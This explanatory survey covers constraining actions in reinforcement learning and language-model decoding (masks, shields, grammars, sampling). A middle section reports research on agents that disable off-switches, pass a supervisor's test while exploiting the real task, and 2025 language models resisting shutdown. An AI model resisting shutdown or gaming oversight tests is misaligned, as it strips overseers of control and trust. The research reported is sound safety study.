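Projection in the policy without a repair was the worst method on every task except the pendulum, as the gradient analysis would suggest. With a repair, it was the best on three tasks and close to the best on the drone. The distance term did best in the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles and the best legal actions tend to lie on the edge of the legal set.

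The comparison favours the repaired methods somewhat, because each had four chances to find a good result and the unrepaired ones had one. The results also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 in the navigation task. Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests support a more modest conclusion, that at least one repaired version of projection in the policy always matched or beat projection in the environment with a penalty, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to train.

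A badly chosen penalty can do more harm than aliasing. On the pendulum, A2C's return improved from −177 without a penalty to −25 with w = 0.5, but was −156 with w = 2. In the navigation task, its return fell from −19 without a penalty to −56 with w = 2. The larger penalty also increased the number of illegal proposals, with the average number of corrections per episode rising from 57 to 100.

These results weaken Krasowski and colleagues' advice against projection. Much of its poor performance may have come from aliasing, which a penalty can repair, and they had already found in their own tests that a penalty helped. But Markgraf and colleagues compared projection only with other forms of projection, so their results don't contradict the earlier finding that random replacement works better on the drone.

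### Adding the constraint only at deployment

Adding a constraint after training would let a designer apply a new rule to an existing program without retraining it. A penalty can't do this, because it works by changing what the program learns during training. A mask or projection added after training can keep every action legal, but the program may no longer work.

Suppose a self-driving car learns to brake for obstacles in a simulator where it can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop, and it learns to start braking at that distance. To protect the passengers, the designer then limits braking to 4 metres per second every second and projects any stronger braking onto the limit. The car now needs 50 metres to stop but still starts braking at 25. It hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, although every action it took was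 legal. A car that trained with the limit would have learned to brake earlier.

Under Krasowski and colleagues' definition, a safe action must also have a safe continuation. A filter using this definition would prevent the crash by forcing the car to brake 50 metres from the obstacle, whatever the policy proposed. However, the filter rather than the policy would then determine the car's important actions.

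Softmax policies have a subtler problem. Suppose three actions in some state are worth 10, 8 and 0, and training adjusts their logits separately. Eventually the policy almost always takes the first action, so the other two are worth about 2 and 10 less than the policy's average. If their probabilities are p and q, training lowers their logits at rates proportional to 2p and 10q. The action whose logit falls faster loses probability relative to the other, so the two rates tend to become equal. When they are equal, the action worth 0 still has a fifth of the probability of the action worth 8.

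If a designer masks the first action after training, the program takes the action worth 8 five times out of six and the action worth 0 otherwise, for an average reward of 6.7. A program trained with the mask would learn to take the action worth 8 almost every time. The mask renormalises the softmax probabilities correctly, but training without it did little to separate the probabilities of the two remaining actions, because the program hardly ever took them.

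A new constraint can also send a program into unfamiliar states. If a rule closes its usual route, the detour may require an action, such as opening a door, that was illegal in every state the program visited during training. Zabounidis and colleagues' theorem covers this situation, so the program may reach the door with almost no chance of opening it. The mask doesn't restore the action's probability relative to the other legal actions.

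Earlier decisions may also be wrong. Boutilier and colleagues' agent kept going to a state for an action that was rarely available there. A program trained without the constraint makes the same mistake when the constraint rules the action out entirely. Masking the final action does not change the route to that state, so the designer has to train or retrain the program with the constraint in place. If the constraint is likely to vary in use, the program can train on varying sets of legal actions, as in Chandak and colleagues' method.

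## How learners respond when their actions are overridden

Something outside the learner can change an action before it takes effect. For example, a supervisor may grab the wheel of a self-driving car, or a filter may replace an illegal action with a legal one. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study what a learner learns when its actions are overridden. Some algorithms learn as if the override did not exist, while others give up reward to avoid it.

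### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt start from an ordinary Markov decision process, with its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. They add a rule

P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the program's policy is π. The result is a modified-action Markov decision process, or MAMDP. If P_A(a | π, s) always equals π(a | s), nothing interferes and the process is an ordinary one.

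Action masks and replacement maps both fit this definition. For a mask, P_A sets the illegal probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. But P_A can depend on the whole policy, not only on the action proposed in the current state. For example, a supervisor might run the program in a simulator and, if it misbehaves in the simulator, stop it in the real world. P_A can also describe a worn-out motor, or the rounding errors that appear when engineers compress a network.

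An override can create two kinds of incentive. A program has a state incentive if it gains by steering towards states where the override interferes less. It has a policy incentive if it gains by changing its policy so that the override leaves its current action alone. An algorithm has neither incentive if it learns the same policy whatever P_A is.

### What each algorithm assumes about the next action

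Q-learning and its relative Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After each step, the program sees the executed action a, the reward r and the next state s′, and moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γQ(s′, a′).

The algorithms differ in which next action, a′, they use in this target. Sarsa normally uses the action the program takes next, but when an action is overridden, this could mean either the proposed action or the executed one. Langlois and Everitt call these two versions Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa, respectively. They also consider evolution strategies, which search for a policy directly by trying random variations and favouring those with a higher total reward.

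| Algorithm | Next action in the update | Response to the override |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimated value | Ignores it |
| Virtual Sarsa | A draw from the program's own policy | Ignores it |
| Empirical Sarsa | The executed action | Avoids states where it will cost reward |
| Evolution strategies | None, since only total reward counts | Adapts in any way that raises reward |

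P_A doesn't appear in Q-learning's target, so Q-learning learns the same values as it would without an override. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same values once its policy settles on the action with the highest estimated value in each state.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides from the next step onwards, but it chooses its current action as if it were certain to take effect. It therefore has a state incentive but no policy incentive. Evolution strategies can have both incentives.

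*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example with two states. In state 1, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leads back to state 1. In state 2, action a also gives a reward of 1, but at least half the time a supervisor forces the program to take an action that gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

1. Without the supervisor, always taking a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.
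2. Always taking b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and the supervisor never intervenes.
3. With the supervisor, taking a is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, even if every later step pays the full 1.

Q-learning takes action a because it learns values as if there were no supervisor. Empirical Sarsa takes action b, so it never enters the state where the supervisor would intervene.

Empirical Sarsa may also have nothing to converge to, because in some cases no policy is the best response to its own action values. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, action 2 gives a reward of −2 and ends it, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the program choose again. The override replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy always picks action 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 under any policy that sometimes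 picks action 1 instead, so the program should always pick action 3. Once it does, the override applies and action 3 is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the program should switch to action 1, but then the override no longer applies and action 3 is the better choice again.

### The same override around different learners

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in an environment where the reward has a flaw. The program chooses between a real task and a simulated one, but 10% of the time it gets the other one. In the real task, the reward is 2 for completing the task properly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. In the simulation, the rewards are 0 and 1. Whenever the program enters the real task, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the program exploits the flaw during the test, the supervisor aborts the real task and the program receives a penalty of 3.

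All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
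| What the designer wanted | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning never learned to stop proposing the exploit, because its update assigns the penalty of 3 to the abort action that the supervisor imposed instead of to the exploit. Langlois and Everitt nevertheless argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best of the four algorithms for the supervisor, since their low scores come from an obvious fault. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which passes the test but misuses the real task.

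They also adapted two small grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues had designed. In one, a supervisor may stop the program on its way to a goal unless it first disables an off-switch. In the other, drinking a bottle of whisky gives the program a small reward, but 90% of its actions are then replaced by random ones. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which don't account for changes to their actions, left the off-switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies do account for them, and avoided the whisky but disabled the off-switch. No algorithm therefore got both right. Some runs of Virtual Sarsa also switched between strategies during training in the off-switch world, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

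A wrapper can therefore guarantee legal actions whatever learning algorithm is inside it, but it can't guarantee what behaviour the algorithm will learn. To predict that, the designer needs to know which algorithm it is and which action it records. If Q-learning records the executed action, the values it learns don't account for the override. If it records its own proposal, as it does when projection is part of the environment, it treats the override as part of the environment too, and learns to avoid states where the override reduces reward. Langlois and Everitt point out that recording the proposal would fix the whisky problem. This fix works only when the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it wouldn't cover a supervisor who tests the policy in other states.

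### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had studied a narrower kind of override, in which a person presses a button and a fixed interruption policy takes over for a while. Once someone has pressed the button, the program hands over control in state s with probability θI(s). Here I(s) is the probability that the designer intends, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits it. Both are settings of the program and don't measure how often people press the button. The executed policy is

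θI(s)π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a | s),

where π_INT is the interruption policy. They call a learner safely interruptible if its own policy π still converges to what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Q-learning meets this condition without changes. Ordinary Sarsa does not, because it learns the value of the policy that includes the interruptions. Changing one term in Sarsa's update fixes this, so that the update uses an action drawn from π even during an interruption. The modified algorithm is the same as Virtual Sarsa.

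Leike and colleagues suggested that Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently to overrides because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa is on-policy. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and, like Q-learning, ignores overrides, so the difference depends on which action goes into the update. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to bias the learner, so it isn't a reliable alternative.

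A learner should not always ignore interruptions. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand, but it won't do so if it learns as if the switch-off never happens. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Why the guarantee needs a leaky override

The convergence theorems assume a finite set of states and actions, bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed. They also assume that the program executes every action in every state infinitely often. Choosing at random now and then is normally enough to meet this last condition, but not under an override, which may replace the random choices too.

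Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail. On the nth visit to a state, the program explores with probability c/√n, and an interruption fails to take effect with probability c′/√n. With m possible actions, each one then has a probability of at least

(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn)

of being executed on that visit. Both exploration and failed interruptions become rare, but the sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, which is enough to ensure that the program executes every action infinitely often.

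A designer who needs every action to be legal can't accept interruptions that sometimes fail. If c′ and I(s) are both 1 and someone presses the button on every visit, about 200 of the first 10,000 interruptions fail. Q-learning gives the program no reason to stop proposing an illegal action that earns a high reward, so the program would take an illegal action in many of those cases.

If the override never fails, an illegal action keeps its starting estimate forever. The same happens when a mask covers the program's choices but not the maximum in the Q-learning update. The theorem promises that the learned values will describe the world without the override, but in these cases they may not. Taking the maximum over only the legal actions avoids this error, but the program then accounts for the constraint and may prefer states where it has more freedom.

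The override rule also has to stay fixed for Empirical Sarsa, because its target depends on P_A and changes whenever the rule does. Q-learning's target doesn't contain P_A, so the rule can change without harm as long as the program keeps trying every action.

### Acting as if an event could not happen

Indifference methods change the reward instead of the learning algorithm. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes effective disbelief, which makes an agent act as if some event X were impossible. The designer sets the reward to a constant, such as zero, whenever X happens.

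Let I_X be 1 if X happens and 0 otherwise, and let R be the original reward. An agent that was certain X wouldn't happen would choose the policy with the highest value of

E[(1 − I_X)R] / (1 − P(X)).

An agent with accurate beliefs and the altered reward maximises the numerator of this fraction. If its choice of policy can't affect P(X), the denominator is constant, so both agents choose the same policy.

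A simplified version of Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example shows why the condition matters. Each morning, before anyone knows the weather, a robot chooses between sorting boxes inside, for a reward of 0.6, and fetching boxes from outside, for a reward of 1. It rains on half of all days, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside.

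- **If the reward is zero on every rainy day,** going outside is still worth 0.5 but staying in is worth only 0.3. The robot goes outside, as it would if it never rained.
- **If the reward is zero on days when someone shuts the robot down,** nothing changes. The robot can avoid a shutdown by staying in, so the event isn't beyond its influence.

The method can also make a system act as if rare inspections were certain. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to anyone with a wristband. To sell more drinks, it gives everybody a wristband. Staff check the ID of a random 1% of customers. If the robot's rewards count only when staff check an ID, its best policy is to give wristbands and drinks only to people who are probably adults. A program that had to learn this by trial and error would get useful rewards from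 about one customer in a hundred.

The designer could instead base the reward for selling drinks on whether the customer would have received a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't change that, so the robot gains nothing by doing so.

Another method compensates the agent for a change by giving it the reward it would have expected if the change had not occurred. In the warehouse, a robot that received 1 for every day someone shut it down would value going outside at 1 and have no reason to avoid the shutdown. The same correction turns ordinary Sarsa into the safely interruptible version, while Q-learning needs no correction. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes Orseau and Armstrong's approach roughly this way, as updating the learner as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

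These methods don't require the designer to understand the original reward in detail, which is useful when the reward is a large neural network. But they require either an accurate estimate of what the agent would have earned or an event whose probability the agent believes it can't influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that compensation is unstable. An agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the compensation mechanism, so it has no reason to preserve it.

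### Planners that model the override

Q-learning ignores overrides because of a false assumption built into its update. A program that plans with an accurate model of the world, including the override, doesn't make this assumption. In the two-state example, it would compare 1.75 with 1.8 and stay in state 1. Orseau and Armstrong use this example to prove that a policy that is optimal given the interruptions isn't safely interruptible in general. *Discovering Agents* (2022) likewise says that in modified-action processes it is generally suboptimal to ignore what one knows about how decisions get overridden.

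Orseau and Armstrong show that an idealised planner can learn to act well in any deterministic, computable environment and still be safely interruptible. The planner finds the first model that fits its observations and follows the best policy for that model. Its models cover the environment, but interruptions count as part of its own behaviour, so it plans as if it will carry out whatever it decides. Great predictive power is therefore compatible with being safely interruptible, provided that the planner leaves interruptions out of its plans.

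*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that take overrides into account when they plan. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, or make a press more or less likely. It predicts the results of each action and cares about those results, but not about whether it interfered with the button. Such an agent reliably acts to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to follow one.

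Thorstad accepts the proof but disputes how much it shows about dangerous situations. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an agent that learns this may come to prefer shutdown. An agent that gives weight to people's wishes also won't be indifferent between complying with a request and frustrating it. The incentive therefore depends on the agent's values and beliefs, which a designer doesn't know if they treat the agent as a black box.

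### Evidence from recent agents

Thorstad reviews tests on language models from 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown had priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the prompt also explained how to comply.

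Much of the resistance may therefore have come from conflicting instructions, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. The experiments measured how trained models react to an announced shutdown, not what a learner learns from repeated overrides during training, so they don't test the convergence theorems.

The theorems also reveal little about reinforcement learning for language models, which usually relies on policy gradients. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt ran one small experiment with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the override tended to choose actions that the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and received an average reward of −0.46. Evolution strategies mostly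 proposed the worst action and received 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals between the first two actions and received −0.54, so it neither ignored the override as Q-learning does nor made good use of it. Langlois and Everitt left an explanation to future work.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad also discusses, trained deep reinforcement-learning agents in grid worlds to have no preference about how long an episode lasts. They measured this with

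Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's policy leads to an episode of length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that always picks the longer one scores 0, and one that picks each half the time scores 1. The agents learned to be almost perfectly neutral while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

An agent that is neutral about episode length collects less reward than a maximiser when longer episodes are worth more. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short episode or ten in a long one. A maximiser collects ten, while a neutral agent chooses each length equally often and averages 5.5. Thorstad notes that examples of this kind can make the loss arbitrarily large.

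## Legality over a sequence of steps

A program can take only legal actions and still reach a state where it has none left. Suppose a delivery vehicle makes a legal turn into Dock Road. One exit is for buses only, the other has a no-entry sign, and U-turns, reversing and parking are illegal there. An action mask that checks only whether an action is legal in the current state would allow the turn into Dock Road and then rule out every action the vehicle could take next.

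### Removing dead ends

If the designer has a model of where each action can lead, they can delete the actions that lead to trouble before the program runs.

1. Find every state in which no legal action remains.
2. Delete every action, in any state, that could lead to one of those states.
3. Repeat until a round deletes nothing.

For example, suppose the vehicle starts in Market Street, where it can turn into High Street or Mill Lane. High Street leads back to Market Street, and Mill Lane leads only to Dock Road.

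| Street | Legal turns at first | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Street | High Street, Mill Lane | High Street, Mill Lane | High Street |
| High Street | Market Street | Market Street | Market Street |
| Mill Lane | Dock Road | None | None |
| Dock Road | None | None | None |

The third round deletes nothing, so the algorithm stops. Mill Lane has a legal exit, but the vehicle still has to avoid it.

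If there are finitely many actions, the algorithm always stops, because every round except the last deletes at least one. Each remaining action leads only to states that still have an action, so a program that starts in one of those states and takes only remaining actions never gets stuck. The algorithm deletes only the actions it must, because after any deleted action, no later choices could guarantee that the program stays legal. If the starting state loses all its actions, no program can give that guarantee, and the designer learns this in advance.

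This procedure is agnostic, but it only produces a smaller legal set for each state. The designer still has to confine the optimiser to that set.

The word "could" in step 2 makes the algorithm strict. The algorithm deletes a turn with a one-in-a-million chance of ending in Dock Road, and if every action carries a risk like that, it deletes them all. An infinite penalty has the same weakness. A designer who can tolerate some risk can use a budget instead.

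### Shields and invariant sets

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat the problem as a game between a program and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses what the program observes, and the program then chooses an action. The program wins if it never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the program can win no matter what the environment does. A shield is a component that blocks every action that could take the program out of this region. The algorithm above finds the same region if we count unsafe states as dead ends from the start.

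A published example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, while the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

- **The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.** In three seconds the tank could gain 6 litres, and from 94 it would reach 100.
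- **It forbids closing the valve below 4 litres.** In three seconds the tank could lose 3 litres, and from 3 it would be empty.

The designer doesn't have to work out these limits, because they follow from solving the game, which has 602 states in this case.

The shield needs only a rough model of the environment, but the model must include everything the environment might do. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield always leaves at least one action available, and that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. A crude model can therefore make the shield block actions that are actually harmless. The guarantee no longer holds if the environment does something the model excludes, such as a pipe delivering 5 litres per second.

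A shield can act as an action mask, by giving the program a list of safe actions, or as a replacement map, by correcting the program's choice afterwards. In the second case, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the program submit a ranking of actions instead of a single action. The shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and picks one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe. If the program ranks every action by the value it assigns, this selects the safe action with the highest assigned value, whereas an arbitrary substitute may be much worse.

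Control engineers use the same idea for systems with continuous states. The safe sets that Krasowski and colleagues computed for the pendulum and the drone, which the system can always stay inside, are control-invariant sets. The winning region is the largest such set that contains no unsafe state. Suppose a car is d metres from a cliff, drives at v metres per second and can brake by b metres per second every second. It can stop in time exactly when

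v² ≤ 2bd.

States that satisfy this condition form an invariant set because, under full braking, both sides of the inequality fall at the same rate, so it still holds until the car stops. A rule that prohibited only driving off the cliff would not forbid any action until the car could no longer stop in time.

The designer may not be able to compute the whole invariant set. As Krasowski and colleagues explain, the program can instead check each proposed action at run time. It predicts every state that could result from taking the action and then a fixed sequence of further actions. It accepts the action only if the whole sequence stays safe and ends somewhere safe. For a car, the further actions might be to brake and stop at the side of the road.

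### Rules about history

Some rules depend on what the program has already done. For example, a company might forbid its program from sending a customer two reminders in a row. Whether a reminder is legal then depends on the previous action, which the current state may not record.

The solution is to add a small memory to the state. An automaton, which is a machine with a finite number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them, records the part of the history that the rule depends on. For the reminder rule, it needs only two internal states, "the last action was a reminder" and "the last action was something else". If s is the original state and m is the automaton's state, the program treats the pair (s, m) as its state. It updates m after each action, and reminders are illegal when m is "the last action was a reminder". For the water tank, the automaton needs six internal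 states, because it must track whether the valve is open or closed and whether the valve has been in that position for one, two, or at least three seconds.

A learner should receive the memory as well as the mask. If an action is valuable but the program can't take it twice in a row, the same state s is worth more when the action is available, and a learner given only s has to average the two cases. The algorithm for finding dead ends also has to run on pairs of state and memory. If a reminder is the only possible action in some state, and the program can't send two in a row, that state is a dead end immediately after a reminder but not otherwise.

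Each extra rule can multiply the number of pairs. Ten rules with two memory states each multiply it by up to 1,024. In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues reduce this growth by writing a formula for each action that defines which histories make it legal. To evaluate the formulas, the program needs only the current facts and whether each part of each formula was true one step ago. The number of features added to the state therefore grows in proportion to the length of the formulas, whereas the time needed to build a shield can grow doubly exponentially with the length of its rules. Varricchione and colleagues also prove that a learner given these features can find the best policy that obeys the mask.

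This comparison leaves out some of the designer's work. Varricchione and colleagues' mask for the water tank contains the limits of 93 and 4 litres, which a shield would calculate by looking ahead. The theorem also assumes that at least one action is always permitted, and their formulas for the tank break this assumption if opening and closing are the only actions. If the valve opens at 93 litres and the level reaches 95 a second later, the mask forbids keeping the valve open, because the level is above 93, and forbids closing it, because it has been open for only one second. The limit of 93 should apply only when the valve is closed and about to open. A designer could find this mistake by running the algorithm for dead ends on the masked states.

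### When nothing is legal

The legal set can still be empty after a designer removes every dead end in the model. For example, the city might close the last exit while the vehicle is in the street. The safety check may also be too cautious. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish safe actions from those a program can prove safe, and the second set may be empty even when the first is not.

A designer can prepare a fallback action. A program that checks each action as it runs always has a fallback, because it accepts an action only after finding a safe plan for continuing afterwards. If the next check fails or takes too long, the program follows that plan. Krasowski and colleagues note that a fixed fallback controller may be the only feasible option when there isn't time to compute the safe set.

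A program can also refuse. For example, one that writes database queries can return an error and leave the request to a person. This works only if refusing is legal. If a form requires a flight number and has no field for "no suitable flight", a program that must fill it in has to invent a flight. The designer should therefore include refusal among the legal outputs.

A vehicle in traffic can't always avoid breaking a rule by stopping, because standing still may be illegal too. When every option is illegal, it needs to rank the violations. In Dock Road, driving 50 metres in the bus lane is probably better than passing the no-entry sign and meeting oncoming traffic. But the mildest violation now may lead to worse ones later. If reversing is a lesser offence than using the bus lane, but the vehicle then has to reverse along the whole of Mill Lane, the bus lane may be the better choice. The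 vehicle should therefore rank whole sequences of actions, for example by giving each violation a penalty and minimising the total.

Such a ranking also creates a loophole. Suppose the bus lane is the fastest way across town, and the program may use it only when nothing else is legal. A maximiser that plans ahead would enter Dock Road on purpose, so that it had no other legal move. To prevent this, the designer should first remove the avoidable dead ends, then allow exceptions only for those the model couldn't predict.

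Designers often weaken the rule itself. Krasowski and colleagues describe "legal safety" in autonomous driving, where a violation doesn't count against the program if other road users made it inevitable. Under this definition, a car hit from behind while stopped at a red light has broken no rule.

### Language models and grammars

A language model writes one token at a time, but many rules apply to the whole text. For instance, a database query has to follow the syntax of its language, and a program that reads the query may crash if a single bracket is missing. Programmers write such rules as a formal grammar, which defines the legal strings.

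Grammar-constrained decoding enforces a grammar with a token mask. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. The system sets the probability of every other token to zero. This works with any model if the system can access the probabilities of all tokens at each step. The parser needs some preparation for each grammar. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) made this preparation about 18 times faster in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*.

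The parser allows a token only if at least one legal text begins with the text so far plus that token, so the mask removes dead ends. The problem is easier than with a vehicle because the model writes every token, whereas other drivers can interfere with a vehicle's plan. A length limit can still cut the text off before the last bracket.

### Masking and conditioning

The mask guarantees a legal text, but it can change which legal texts the model tends to write. Suppose a model's first token is `a` with probability 0.9 and `b` with probability 0.1. Without the mask, the rest of the text has a 1% chance of being legal after `a` and a 100% chance after `b`. Both tokens can lead to a legal text, so the mask allows both, and the model still starts with `a` 90% of the time.

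Now suppose we let the model write freely and keep only the legal texts. It produces a legal text starting with a with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one starting with b with probability 0.1. The share that starts with a is

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 0.083,

or about 8%. This is conditioning on legality, and it gives the model's own distribution over whole texts, restricted to the legal ones.

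The mask doesn't distort a single choice, because softmax keeps the odds between the remaining options. The distortion comes from renormalising at every step. If L_t is the total probability of the legal tokens at step t, masking gives a legal text x of n tokens the probability

P(x) / (L_1 × L_2 × … × L_n),

where P(x) is its original probability. If every legal text had the same product in the denominator, masking would agree with conditioning. In the example, the product is 0.01 for texts that start with a and 1 for those that start with b, so masking makes the first kind 100 times as likely relative to the second as it should be.

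To condition correctly while still writing one token at a time, the system needs the survival probability h, the chance that the model would finish a given beginning legally if it wrote freely. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the right probability of the next token v after a beginning y is

P(v | y) × h(yv) / h(y).

In the example, h is 0.01 after a, 1 after b and 0.109 at the start, so the formula gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, again about 8%. The mask in effect replaces h(yv) with 1 whenever a legal ending exists, however unlikely. Calculating h exactly generally requires adding up the probabilities of all legal endings, and there are far too many.

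Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, show the effect in a real model. They prompted Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1, and about 90% of its outputs did. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. With the mask, only about 30% of the strings ended with a 1. The model generated 0 as its first digit about half the time, and the mask then forced it to write 00000.

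Conditioning is sometimes the wrong choice. Suppose a is "yes", b is "no", and the format allows only one word. If the model says "yes" 90% of the time but nearly always adds an explanation when it does, conditioning makes it answer "no" 92% of the time, because its "no" answers are shorter. Masking keeps "yes" at 90%, which is probably a better guide to the model's answer. Masking restricts the model's choice of each token, while conditioning restricts its choice of a whole text. To choose between them, the designer has to know why so many continuations were illegal.

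### Sampling from the legal texts

The simplest way to condition is rejection sampling, in which the model generates whole texts without constraints until one is legal. This can take a long time. In one problem that *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes, only 2 of 500 samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct satisfied the grammar.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns from its earlier samples. It starts with ordinary masking, which amounts to estimating the survival probability as 1 for every beginning that can still end legally. After each sample, it goes back through the text and subtracts the probability of the tokens that the mask removed from its estimates. In the example with a and b, suppose illegal tokens hold 99% of the probability after a. Once the algorithm has sampled a text starting with a, it lowers the estimate for a from 1 to 0.01, so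 the next sample has about an 8% chance of starting with a. The estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows.

Park and colleagues tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on 30 program synthesis problems, where the model has to write a small program that meets a specification, and 6 sentence parsing problems. They drew 2,000 samples for each problem. ASAp came closer than masking to the model's own distribution in both kinds of synthesis problem, but not in parsing. On one synthesis problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 of masking's. On another, ASAp produced 69 correct samples and masking produced 363, because masking happened to favour the most likely answer. The two methods solved nearly the same set of problems.

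ASAp can also be slow. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp works like sampling without replacement, since it rules out each mistake it finds and tries again. When mistakes are common, their number grows exponentially with the length of the text, and ASAp performs about as badly as rejection sampling.

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several texts in parallel and shifts computation toward the promising ones. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed using it to steer language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023), and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues developed it further in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025). Each partial text, called a particle, has a weight that starts at 1.

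1. **Extend:** add a token to each particle, using the mask.
2. **Reweight:** multiply each particle's weight by L_t, the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed.
3. **Resample:** when a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that heavy ones are copied and light ones tend to disappear.

The weights undo the distortion from the mask. If nine of ten particles start with *a* and one starts with *b*, the nine have a combined weight of 0.09 and the one has a weight of 1, so *a*'s share is 0.09/1.09, or about 8%. The correction works only if some particle starts with *b*. With ten particles, there is a 35% chance that none does, and then every text starts with *a*.

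The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing part of a program to see whether it crashes. Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten particles on four tasks. The scores measure accuracy, except on the molecule task, where they measure how drug-like the molecules are.

| Task | No constraint | Masking | Sequential Monte Carlo with extra checks |
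|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal formally | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Designing molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Data science in Python | 0.213 | Not used | 0.407 |
| Database queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

Most of the improvement over masking came from the extra checks and resampling. Correcting the weights alone never reduced accuracy significantly, but its gains were modest. The distortion that Park and colleagues found is therefore real, but may matter little for the accuracy of this kind of output. Loula and colleagues suggest that the distortion is worse when the constrained output is ordinary prose.

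### Learning the correction in advance

Both methods repeat much of their work for every request. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a small model, SHIM, once for each grammar to estimate the survival probability. They let the language model write 1,000 texts freely and record whether each finished text is legal. At each token, they also record the parser's state, how far the text has got through the current word or symbol, and which token came next. SHIM learns to predict legality from these three. When the system writes a new text, it multiplies the probability of each permitted token by SHIM's estimate. The mask still applies, so every text that finishes is legal.

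They compared several methods on 14 grammars for small programs. The table shows the average divergence from the model's own distribution over legal texts (0 is a perfect match) and the average time per text.

| Method | Divergence | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
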